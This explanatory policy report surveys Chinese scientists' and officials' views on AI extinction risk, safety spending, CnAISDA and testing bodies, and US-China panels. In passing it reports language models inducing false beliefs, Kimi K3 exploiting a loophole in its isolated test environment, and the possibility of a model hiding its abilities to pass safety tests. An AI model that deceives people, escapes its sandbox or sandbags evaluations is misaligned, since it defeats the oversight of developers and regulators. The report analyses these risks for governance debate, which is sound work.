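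Finally, Zeng's insistence that current AI understands nothing is hard to reconcile fully with his fear of it. AI can be dangerous without understanding anything, and he thinks it is dangerous partly because it does not know what it is doing. But his theory of how understanding arises creates a problem. Zeng and colleagues write that current AI has no real understanding because it has no self, yet they also cite research in which language models comprehended false beliefs and induced them in other agents. If those models do understand other minds, a machine can do so without the self that Zeng puts at the root of everything. If they only imitate understanding, then imitation is enough to deceive people, and a superintelligence might also imitate the empathy he hopes to give it.

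## The position that the danger is exaggerated or manageable

Gao Wen and Gong Ke expect people to remain able to supervise AI if regulators treat it much like other complicated machines. They argued this on 2 December 2026, on a panel that Xue Lan moderated at the Hong Kong forum. Zeng Yi wants AI to have a moral sense because he expects people to lose the ability to supervise it.

### The Hong Kong panel

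Two days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had each published an essay on the pace of AI. Amodei had first called for slowing the most advanced systems in September. According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), he disclosed in the new essay that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's files, clean up its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. He also asked for laws that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new AI capabilities and let an American safety body block unsafe jumps. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed down too, "at a real competitive cost".

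Gao rejected restrictions that "hinder AI development simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulators to focus on making AI trustworthy, and to restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. He argued that AI is an engineering system that people built, not an uncontrollable force of nature. Both Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* and Faisal's article draw on a South China Morning Post report of 3 December.

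Xue replied that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits they have set. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber adds that he thought recursive self-improvement had already begun, but preferred stronger continuous monitoring of models to a slowdown. Like Gao and Gong, he therefore preferred to keep development going.

The panelists also agreed with the Americans on some points. Gong wanted the law to require companies to report AI incidents, as airlines must report aviation incidents. He also urged China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report, so that they could put into practice the notification mechanism they had announced in September. Gao supported cooperation because it would speed up progress.

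The definition of an accident that Gong asked for would strongly affect which events are reported. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face might not count if an accident means injury or large financial loss, but it clearly would if an accident means a system acting outside the limits its operators set. The second definition would produce many more reports, most of them trivial, but they would include the events that people who fear loss of control want to study.

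### Gao Wen's exception

Gao's exception to "development is paramount" would have to depend on what a system is able to do, as the Beijing red lines do, because a regulator who waits until a system has rewritten its goals may be too late to stop it. Gao therefore seems to accept that governments may restrict a system before it has hurt anyone. Most of the proposals he is counted as opposing rest on that principle.

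How much he concedes in practice depends on what "design limits" means. An airliner has a certified maximum weight and speed, but a language model has no equivalent list, because its makers often discover its abilities only after training. Read literally, the exception could cover most advanced models. If it applies only to systems that alter their own code or objectives without permission, it covers almost nothing that companies sell today.

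The part about goals also misses a common worry, that a system could do harm by faithfully pursuing a badly specified goal without ever rewriting it. The system that prevents all travel to reduce traffic deaths is an example.

Xue's remark raises a further problem. If developers can't tell beforehand which models will cross their limits, regulators can't restrict only those models. They could act after a model has crossed its limits, which is no help if the failure is irreversible, or restrict every model powerful enough that it might cross them, which is close to what Amodei proposes. Gao could answer that better tests will identify the dangerous systems in time. That may be true, but his position would then depend on the tests, and a model that hides its abilities could pass them.

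The two sides are closest on recursive self-improvement, which took up much of the panel's time. Amodei wants a speed limit on it, according to Free Press Journal. A system that designs its own successor could give it different goals, so a regulator applying Gao's exception would probably start with self-improving systems too.

They still disagree more about general rules such as the 60-to-90-day wait. But Chinese companies have been through longer delays. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalled that in 2023 they held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Most of the testing that regulators now require concerns political and social content. If concern about content can justify a delay that long, concern about loss of control arguably can too.

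### Aircraft, markets and evidence

Gong is right that engineered systems differ from natural forces such as earthquakes, because engineers can change an AI system, test the new version and decide not to release it. But people often lose control of things they built. In 1988 an American graduate student released a small program meant to spread quietly across the internet. He misjudged how often it would copy itself, and it crippled thousands of computers before he could do anything about it.

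His comparison with civil aviation is good evidence that strict rules and innovation can coexist, but aviation rules are stricter than anything he or Gao proposed for AI. Before a new airliner may carry passengers, its maker must show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which regulators usually take to mean less than one chance in a billion per hour of flight. The 2025 superintelligence statement would also put the burden of proof on the maker.

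Aviation regulators also take aircraft out of service. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, China's regulator was the first to ground the aircraft, in March 2019, and Chinese airlines did not resume commercial flights with it until January 2023. If a Chinese AI regulator had the same powers and used them as readily, Zeng Yi might have few objections.

The comparison is weaker as a reason for confidence, because aviation became safe partly because people studied crashes. Mandatory reporting could help people learn from AI failures in the same way, particularly if it included near misses, but it could not help with a first failure that nobody survived.

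Gong's objection to company chiefs setting the pace is fair, since Amodei and Altman would be judging their own products and their rivals'. But market forces reflect the same companies' interests and respond poorly to harm that falls on outsiders. Suppose a company worth $500 billion releases a system that has one chance in 1,000 of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is at most $500 million, a hundredth as much. An unregulated market would give the company far too little reason for caution. Governments regulate aviation partly for this reason, so Gong's own example counts against relying on markets.

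### Doubts about today's methods

Other scientists doubt that large language models deserve the excitement around them. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects several of their remarks. Mei Hong, a professor at Peking University and former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people exaggerate isolated successes and generalise from them, which leads to overpromising. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". He thought public enthusiasm for large models had pushed basic research aside.

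Neither man was discussing extinction in the remarks Fu quotes. Their remarks answer Andrew Yao only if we assume that superintelligence must be far off if language models are overrated. Zhu would be an odd person to cite for that assumption, because he directs a state-backed programme to build AGI and disagrees with the route most companies are taking.

Some sceptical judgements have also quickly become outdated. In April 2025 Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, said that large models still had a significant gap to close before they could serve as production tools. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, expected AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. Kernels are small, heavily optimised programs that do the arithmetic for AI models. This is one engineer's forecast about one skill and does not show that superintelligence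 is near, but writing kernels is the kind of work that speeds up AI development.

Chinese company leaders may hold a more moderate version of this doubt. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the LessWrong blogger jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that they take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. These leaders also talk openly about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Yao Shunyu of Tencent has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". If AI systems can improve AI, there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level, though shortages of chips or data might slow it there.

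Doubt that current methods can produce superintelligence lowers the estimated risk but does not remove it. Someone who is 80% sure that they never will, and who thinks superintelligence would bring a 10% chance of losing control, should still put the overall risk at 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. That is far above what aviation regulators accept. The doubt is also a weak argument against prohibiting superintelligence. If today's methods cannot produce it, companies that rely on them would give up very little by promising not to build it. The doubt is a much better argument against a general pause, which would give up useful models to prevent something they could not become.

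### Present harms

Many Chinese experts talk mainly about AI harms that are already happening or close at hand. Fu's collection includes economists who fear that AI will put people out of work and widen inequality, and officials who worry about false data misleading the public. It also includes warnings from Tan Tieniu, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that provinces are duplicating one another's AI projects and could end up with overcapacity and bad debts.

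*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with threats to political security such as fabricated videos of senior leaders that might cause unrest. He called for stronger party leadership and better monitoring but did not propose slowing development.

Few of these people argue explicitly that extinction risk should be dealt with later; they mostly don't mention it. They could reasonably argue that unemployment and fraud are certain and measurable, and that a government that deals with them will build up the inspectors and laws it would need for worse dangers. Zhang Bo made a similar point in 2022 when he called poor control of existing neural networks an immediate worry.

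The case for addressing present harms first depends on the assumption that this work also prepares people for loss of control. Some of it does, such as incident reporting, but in other areas the two compete. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the tests Chinese companies must run before release take many hours of staff time, and that the overwhelming majority of those hours go on content. A team that spends its time checking whether a model gives unacceptable answers about politics learns little about whether the model would copy itself to another computer. Lee thinks Chinese developers give priority to these rules because breaking them could endanger their business, which makes long-term catastrophic risk hard to prioritise.

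### "Also feel the risks"

Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the telecommunications company Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies debate. He said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", according to a Reuters report that Thorbecke quotes. He also acknowledged the need for balance.

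Xu's remark is about timing. It makes sense only if the American risks, which he did not call imaginary, appear at some higher level of capability, and in that case speeding up would bring China to them sooner. A more charitable reading is that people write poor rules for dangers they have never seen, which resembles Zhou Bowen's view that safety researchers need capable models. But those models don't have to be Chinese. Chinese researchers could learn a good deal from detailed American incident reports, which is another argument for the mechanism Gong wants.

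At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also reports that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger than China's. In a conversation covered in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Lin contrasted the "rich-world innovation" of OpenAI with China's "resource-strapped innovation".

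One analyst suggested in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) that the executives voiced such pessimism to lobby Beijing to let them buy powerful foreign chips.

By contrast, Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 points, or 2.7%, in March 2026. The points appear to be ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On that scale, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. More importantly, voters judge how good an answer looks to them, and most of their questions do not test whether a model can break into a computer network.

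Tests of ability suggest a larger gap. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones by some months over the past year. Shen, in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, reports an estimated gap of "100 days". Forecasts for a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington, range from the end of 2026 (a co-founder of Zhipu) to February 2027 (an American think tank).

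Xu is right that Chinese developers are behind, but the delay seems to be a matter of months, which is short compared with the time governments need to write a law or negotiate a treaty. Some of the risks have already reached China. According to Thorbecke, the American company Frontier Security found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its isolated test environment. The gap also doesn't protect China from loss of control elsewhere. A system that escaped from an American laboratory could reach Chinese computers as easily as any others, and a disaster that killed everyone would include people in China.

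### Who gains from a slowdown

Many Chinese commentators suspect that warnings about AI protect whoever is in the lead. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the party-run Global Times that a leader struggling to keep its lead would like everyone else to slow down. Qi (2026) quotes him and two trade researchers in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. None of the three is an AI scientist.

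Ma's argument holds if everyone slows down together, because a country that leads by six months will still lead by six months after both sides stop for a year. Amodei's September essay also openly calls for keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", partly by tightening controls on chip exports, so that American companies have room to slow down. Chinese readers could find the connection between his safety argument and his wish to hold China back in the essay itself.

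If only the leader slows, though, the follower catches up. Ma predicted in September that no company would really slow down, and that each would want the others to. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI both claimed to have slowed down. Outsiders have only the companies' word for this, and Anthropic's six-week delay is short, but the slowdowns count somewhat against the idea that the warnings are only a tactic.

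In an article carried by Tsinghua's CISS, the centre that Fu Ying leads, Dong Ting argues that nobody can yet prove which AI risk is greatest, so countries and companies compete to define it (Dong 2025, *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*). In her view, talk of "existential risks" from the most advanced models draws attention to Silicon Valley and makes its companies indispensable partners in controlling those risks. Europe stresses ethics and trust, where it has experience as a regulator. Dong applies the same analysis to China, whose description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. She still thinks that research, contingency plans and practical safeguards are essential.

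Her even-handedness shows the limits of the argument, because everyone in the debate has an interest, including the sceptics. Gao runs a state-backed laboratory, Gong leads an institute for AI development strategies, and Huawei could sell more AI chips if Chinese developers sped up. Interests are a good reason to check a claim independently, but they don't show that it is false. The suspicion also does little to explain the warnings of Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, who have no American lead to protect.

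Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, starts from the same distrust but takes powerful AI seriously. In a blog post that spread widely in September 2026, he imagined two futures, one of shared abundance and one in which a few companies control the best AI and leave everyone else with weak versions. He especially feared that Anthropic would permanently control the most advanced systems, which he compared to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found that online comments overwhelmingly supported him, and some dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism.

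Liu proposes giving everyone cheap, open AI. That would prevent one company from monopolising it, but a dangerous model could not be recalled once released. He also admitted that he keeps working partly because rival companies would develop their models anyway. The pause letter's signatories described the same competitive pressure and concluded that governments had to intervene.

### Which view is more common

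No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers whether they fear extinction or loss of control. Fu calls scepticism the prevailing consensus and cites a survey by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published in March 2023, in which most experts took a negative view of developing large language models. The survey predates the first Chinese chatbot, as Fu notes, so some of the experts may have changed their minds. It also doesn't show whether they feared extinction or loss of control, because they could have taken a negative view of language models either because they thought them dangerous or because, like Mei Hong, they thought them oversold. The poll that Zeng's centres ran a few weeks later was about the pause letter rather than extinction.

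ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes two claims its author often hears, that China is inherently less worried about AI than the West and that it has recently become convinced of the danger, and finds some evidence for each. The online comments on Liu's post are not a representative sample, because they come from people who chose to read and answer a DeepSeek engineer. The Hong Kong panel is no more representative, but it does show that scientists with official advisory posts disagree about the danger.

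## How much to spend on safety, and who should do the work

Scientists who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree to fund research on making it safer. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi joined Western colleagues in calling for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Even this demand, which should be the easiest of theirs to check, is hard to verify because there is no agreed definition of safety work and no Chinese developer appears to publish a safety budget.

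### A third, a tenth or a half

Mukherjee (2023) reported on 24 October, in *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries*, that leading researchers wanted companies and governments to put at least a third of their AI research and development funding into safety and ethical use. A week later, the signatories of the first IDAIS statement asked leading developers for the same minimum. They also wanted government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion", according to CHAI.

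The researchers' letter was an early version of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. Its 25 authors, who include Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, argue that companies are racing to build systems that act on their own. They say such systems may pursue goals nobody intended, partly because training data never covers every situation a system will meet. Like Zeng Yi, they also warn that people might hand over control voluntarily.

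The paper argues that these problems need dedicated research because more computing power will not solve them. It cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Because technical work may not solve the problems in time, the paper also calls on governments to make developers produce "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. It recommends that outside auditors inspect models from the start of development and that rules tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. Such rules would suit Xue, who thinks ordinary lawmaking is too slow for AI.

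Bengio and colleagues do not derive the figure of one third. They describe it as "comparable" to funding for AI capabilities, though a company that spent a third on safety would still spend twice as much on everything else. It is probably best read as a round number that shows how large a change they want.

Zhang Ya-Qin has asked for much less in China. In late November 2023, a month after the IDAIS statement, he called for spending 10% of capital on safety, according to Sixth Tone. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI proposed that at least a fifth of researchers work on safety. Zhang repeated his figure at the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2024, Yicai reported. In a text dated 6 June 2024, two and a half weeks after the *Science* paper appeared, he wrote that companies, national foundations and research institutes should put more than 10% of their investment in large models into policy and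 technical research on AI risk.

The two demands are technically compatible, because a third is more than a tenth. They also apply to different budgets, since investment in large models is only part of AI research. But a company that spent a tenth on safety would meet Zhang's Chinese proposal and fall far short of the one he signed abroad. He does not explain the difference, but perhaps he chose a figure that Chinese companies might accept.

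Huang Tiejun's call to invest as much in dealing with risks as in development is the most demanding. As a budget rule, it would mean spending half the total on risks. But Logogram translates his wording as matching the "passion" that people invest in development, so he may not have meant money.

At the same March forum, Xue said that misusing AI is cheap but that guarding against the risks costs far more than the harm they might cause, according to the China Development Research Foundation's record of the panel. He probably meant that prevention costs more than misuse, because he also called for more research on AI security at the forum, and the literal claim would be an argument against funding it. That imbalance is a good reason for public funding, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness while defenders have to protect everything.

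### What one billion yuan would buy

Suppose a developer spends 1 billion yuan a year on AI research and development. The table divides the money among six kinds of work. The amounts are invented, but the categories are realistic. The last column shows the share of spending that goes to safety if the company counts that row and all the rows above it as safety work.

| Work | Million yuan | Safety share so far |
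|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment and on how models work inside | 15 | 1.5% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and deception | 25 | 4% |
| Checks on political and social content | 70 | 11% |
| Reducing errors and false statements | 90 | 20% |
| Training models to follow instructions and human preferences | 160 | 36% |
| Building larger and more capable models | 640 | Not counted |

On a narrow definition, the company spends 4% on safety and fails every test. Without changing anything it does, it can pass Zhang's test by also counting the content checks that Chinese regulators require. If it then adds reliability and training on human preferences, it passes the one-third test too.

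Bengio and colleagues would clearly accept the first two rows, because their list of research areas includes overseeing advanced systems, interpreting them, and testing them for dangerous capabilities. They also list robustness, which covers some of the work on errors. Content checks are not on the list, although a company might claim them under "ethical use". Training on human preferences is the hardest to classify, because it is a method of alignment but also turns a raw model into a product that people will buy. Zhou Bowen's laboratory trained SafeWork-R1 for safety and ability together, so even with honest accounting it would be hard to separate the spending on each.

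On the narrow definition, if the company kept its other spending at 960 million yuan, it would have to raise safety spending from 40 million to about 107 million to reach a tenth of the total, 480 million (12 times what it spends now) to reach a third, and 960 million to reach Huang's half. Few companies could find enough trained people to spend that much sensibly within a year, and they would be tempted to relabel existing work if the deadline were strict. A gradual increase with a published definition would be harder to evade.

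Lee's target has a different weakness because it is based only on the number of researchers. Suppose a company spends 40% of its budget on salaries and 60% on computing power. If a fifth of its researchers work on safety, earn average pay and get only 2% of the computing power, safety receives 8% of the budget in salaries and 1.2% in computing, or 9.2% in total. The company would meet Lee's target and narrowly miss Zhang's. Many experiments on advanced models need a great deal of computing power, so a large safety team without access to chips may achieve little.

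### What is actually spent

The 1–3% estimate is for publications worldwide, and safety's share of spending is probably lower. Developers spend heavily on training runs that produce few papers, whereas a theoretical paper on safety may cost only a researcher's salary. There do not seem to be comparable public figures for Chinese state grants or company budgets.

Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies spend far less than a third on safety. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a legal obligation and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people told him that American chip restrictions made this worse, because laboratories short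 of computing power cut back on testing. That is plausible, but companies choose what to cut, and a laboratory that received more chips could use them to train a bigger model instead.

One sign of progress is that ByteDance had a new safety department by October 2026, according to AI Safety in China, though we can infer little from this about its budget.

The scientists' own institutions are a fairer test, since the scientists have some say over how these spend their money. Zhang Hongjiang signed the first IDAIS statement as chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the post Huang now holds. Logogram finds that the academy has not been a major producer of AI safety research, and that its allocation of resources does not match Huang's stance. The Shanghai AI Laboratory does much better, although Zhou's law sets no spending target. The comparison suggests that a scientist's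 signature on a statement is a poor guide to how much their institution spends on safety.

### Rival institutes in Beijing and Shanghai

The IDAIS signatories of October 2023 also wanted a global network of AI safety institutions. Days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes. According to Singer and colleagues, Chinese experts then began to want one for China.

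In June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute at the Beijing Academy's annual conference, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. In July, Communist Party leaders made a system for supervising AI safety one of their goals, which some took as a sign that they would support an institute. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up organisations, and people launched websites claiming to represent a Chinese AI safety institute.

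One of these organisations was Beijing-AISI, which Zeng heads. Beijing Normal University describes it as a research institution supervised by the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. Its job is to connect safety research with companies' self-regulation and government oversight. It works with several universities and companies, including RealAI, Zhang Bo's employer. These connections may help it understand the industry, but it could have to judge its own partners' products.

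Its best-known technical work is ForesightSafety Bench, the set of tests covering 94 classes of threat. Zeng is the first-named contributor to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report by a group that included staff from Alibaba Cloud and the Beijing Academy.

Beijing has kept adding institutions for AI safety and security. The Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor, leads a municipal laboratory on the safety and alignment of superintelligence, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. The laboratory plans pilot work on advanced models. In 2026 the city also opened a testing centre for data and AI security in Mentougou district, according to the municipal government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated*.

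Shanghai has concentrated more of its effort in one place. Zhou's laboratory trains its own large models, so its staff can examine them in ways that outsiders often cannot. The laboratory's evaluation platform, OpenCompass, covers hundreds of tests. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, sees a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the technical tools and Beijing decides which risks to test for and why. The arrangement began partly as a competition, so his description may be generous.

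### CnAISDA

The national body appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Zeng had shown almost the same name on a slide at the United Nations in September 2024, and had presented the network as China's rough equivalent of an AI safety institute. The English name, China AI Safety and Development Association, puts safety first. Singer and colleagues suggest that the different word order reflects what foreign and Chinese audiences want to hear.

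The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) lists CnAISDA's eight founding members: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation, and two bodies connected to the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The Center for Information Industry Development has little to do with AI specifically. Singer and colleagues think it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent industry so that safety specialists do not dominate. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* notes that Beijing-AISI is missing from the list. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*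 reports that CnAISDA's website still lists Zeng among its leaders, along with Andrew Yao, Xue and Zhou.

Fu Ying has been CnAISDA's main public advocate, although its website did not mention her when Singer and colleagues examined it. She said that CnAISDA had government support, and an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, later confirmed this. It is unclear whether that support included money. In 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, budget or research teams, and it used an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

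The founding document of China's representative body calls for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and on "early warning thresholds" for systems that might cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. It also calls for the international community to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating. But it only encourages countries to invest more in safety research. It does not include the demand for a third, though Andrew Yao and Xue had both signed that demand.

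CnAISDA has since mostly held meetings and collected safety commitments from companies. According to Concordia AI, it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety in July 2025. It also reissued safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December, with slightly more emphasis on the most serious risks. DeepSeek signed the original but not the new version. In October 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed a similar international pledge had fulfilled it.

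In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including science officials from foreign embassies. Andrew Yao opened it by describing the risks of misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. He also presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing of advanced models. The Institute for AI International Governance's account describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign safety institutes, so its main role does not seem to have changed.

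### Why a network, and what it costs

A single national institute would have forced the government to choose between organisations that had already claimed the role, and to decide which ministry should control the institute. A network let the government recognise all the main candidates and postpone both decisions. Canada, France and India had already built their institutes out of existing organisations, so China could do the same without looking unusual. Triolo adds that the government often manages important technologies such as semiconductors and biotechnology this way.

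The arrangement also has a practical advantage, since the expertise already existed. Before CnAISDA began, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) found in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* that Chinese bodies were already doing each of the main jobs of the British and American institutes. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory did technical research and evaluation, and the standards committee TC260 wrote standards. Moving these people into a new agency would have taken time and might have produced little extra research.

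The network's weakness is that no member can give orders to another. CAICT is part of the industry ministry's system, the Institute of Automation is part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the universities have their own superiors. If one member found a dangerous model, the others would have no duty to act on its warning. One member's troubles can also harm the network's foreign work. The US government placed the Beijing Academy on a trade blacklist in March 2025, which makes American researchers more cautious about working with it.

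The network is only one reason for this weakness. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names eight ministries, agencies and other bodies with a stake in advanced AI, including the cyberspace regulator, the security ministries and the army. It concludes that China "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". The United States has a similar problem. No single institution there is clearly in charge of evaluating models, and the classified testing process that the government began building in June 2026 is voluntary. A single Chinese institute might have depended just as much on companies' goodwill.

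### Who can test a model before release

CnAISDA does not test models itself, but several of its members do, and so does Beijing-AISI, which is not a member.

| Body | Who stands behind it | Work on testing | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Eight institutions, with government support | None of its own; meetings on methods and standards | Not applicable |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed | Risk tests of Chinese and foreign models | No known power to demand a model |
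| CAICT | Industry ministry | Safety assessments and certificates | Companies register by choice |
| Beijing-AISI | Beijing city government | ForesightSafety Bench | No known power to demand a model |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the strongest technically. But Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally require Alibaba, DeepSeek or another company to hand over a model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. It also competes with the companies whose models it would judge. Most of the models in its 2025 tests were open-weight, so a bad result would have come too late to delay their release.

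CAICT comes closer to a regular inspection service. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies could register their models for tests in June and July 2026, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publish results. Companies have a reason to take part because they can use the certificates in advertising. But they can also leave out any model they expect to fail, which would probably be the one most worth testing.

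Chinese regulators already have the power that these bodies lack, as the delays of 2023 showed. They could add tests for replication, deception and help with weapons to their existing content checks, using methods from Shanghai and Beijing. This would not require a new institute, but a ministry would have to approve it.

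## Where Chinese and Western warnings agree and where they part

Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan have signed several of the same statements as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. A joint statement contains only what every signatory could accept, so it does not show where they differ. Their differences are easier to see when scientists answer questions individually, as two from China and two from the West did on the panel that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired in April 2026.

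### The Capitol Hill panel

Sanders held the panel in Washington on the evening of 29 April. Xue and Zeng joined online at 7 a.m. on 30 April, Beijing time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The Western speakers were Tegmark, who organised the 2023 pause letter, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who initiated that year's extinction statement. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* describes an audience of mostly congressional staff and progressive activists.

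Sanders first asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, and whether Andrew Yao was when he spoke of existential risks. The table draws on Pekingnology's transcript.

| Speaker | Chance of catastrophe | The US-China race | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | Much more than 20% if AI stays unregulated | Whoever wins it loses control | Safety standards before sale; narrow, controllable AI |
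| David Krueger | More than 50% if nobody acts | A common excuse for not stopping | Countries agree to stop |
| Zeng Yi | Agreed with the warnings, gave no number | Did not discuss it | Stop superintelligence for now; redesign AI to be altruistic |
| Xue Lan | Did not answer | An "inaccurate narrative" | Flexible rules; joint work on safety |

Xue did not say whether the warnings were overstated, because Sanders asked him about international cooperation instead. Broadband Breakfast nevertheless reported that all four panellists thought they were not. Xue's own institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, went further in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), reporting that all four thought current assessments may underestimate the risks. In the transcript, Xue speaks only of "great uncertainty". The institute's article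 suggests that he does not mind being associated with the stronger view, but he did not express it on the panel.

The only open disagreement was between Zeng and Krueger. Krueger expected that once superintelligence existed, people would struggle first to stay relevant, then to keep any power over the future, and finally to get the resources they need to survive. Zeng replied that people could become more humane and teach AI to be altruistic. But Krueger assumed that companies would build superintelligence "with the kind of technology that we have", while Zeng assumed a scientific breakthrough that nobody has made. Zeng also called current AI "ill-designed", and Krueger agreed that a future with AI could be very good. They differed mainly in how much hope they placed in such a breakthrough.

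### How Washington reacted

Much of the criticism came before anyone had spoken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Congressman Pat Harrigan, quoted by Fox News, pointed to Tsinghua's ties to the Communist Party and to Beijing's recent decision to block Meta from buying the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said he respected Sanders's concerns but thought them overstated, and he objected to discussing them with an adversary.

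Afterwards the Washington Post published an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". In a Wall Street Journal newsletter column, reprinted in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026), Jack Butler answered "No" when asking whether to collaborate with China on AI. He cited Beijing's use of advanced technology to repress minorities, which neither Chinese panellist had mentioned. He also argued that the Soviet Union often broke arms agreements and, when it did comply, did so only because American force was credible.

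Butler's point about compliance is a serious objection to a treaty that bans superintelligence, because a country could cheat in secret. It matters less for the shared safety standards Xue proposed. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a test for whether a model can copy itself, American researchers can run and judge it without trusting anyone in Beijing.

Xue and Zeng do hold official advisory posts, as the critics said, which is a reason to check what they say. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* went much further, claiming that Beijing appeared to be orchestrating a campaign against American data centres through Sanders. But Sanders had proposed a freeze on new data centres in March, a month before the panel, and neither Xue nor Zeng mentioned data centres during the panel.

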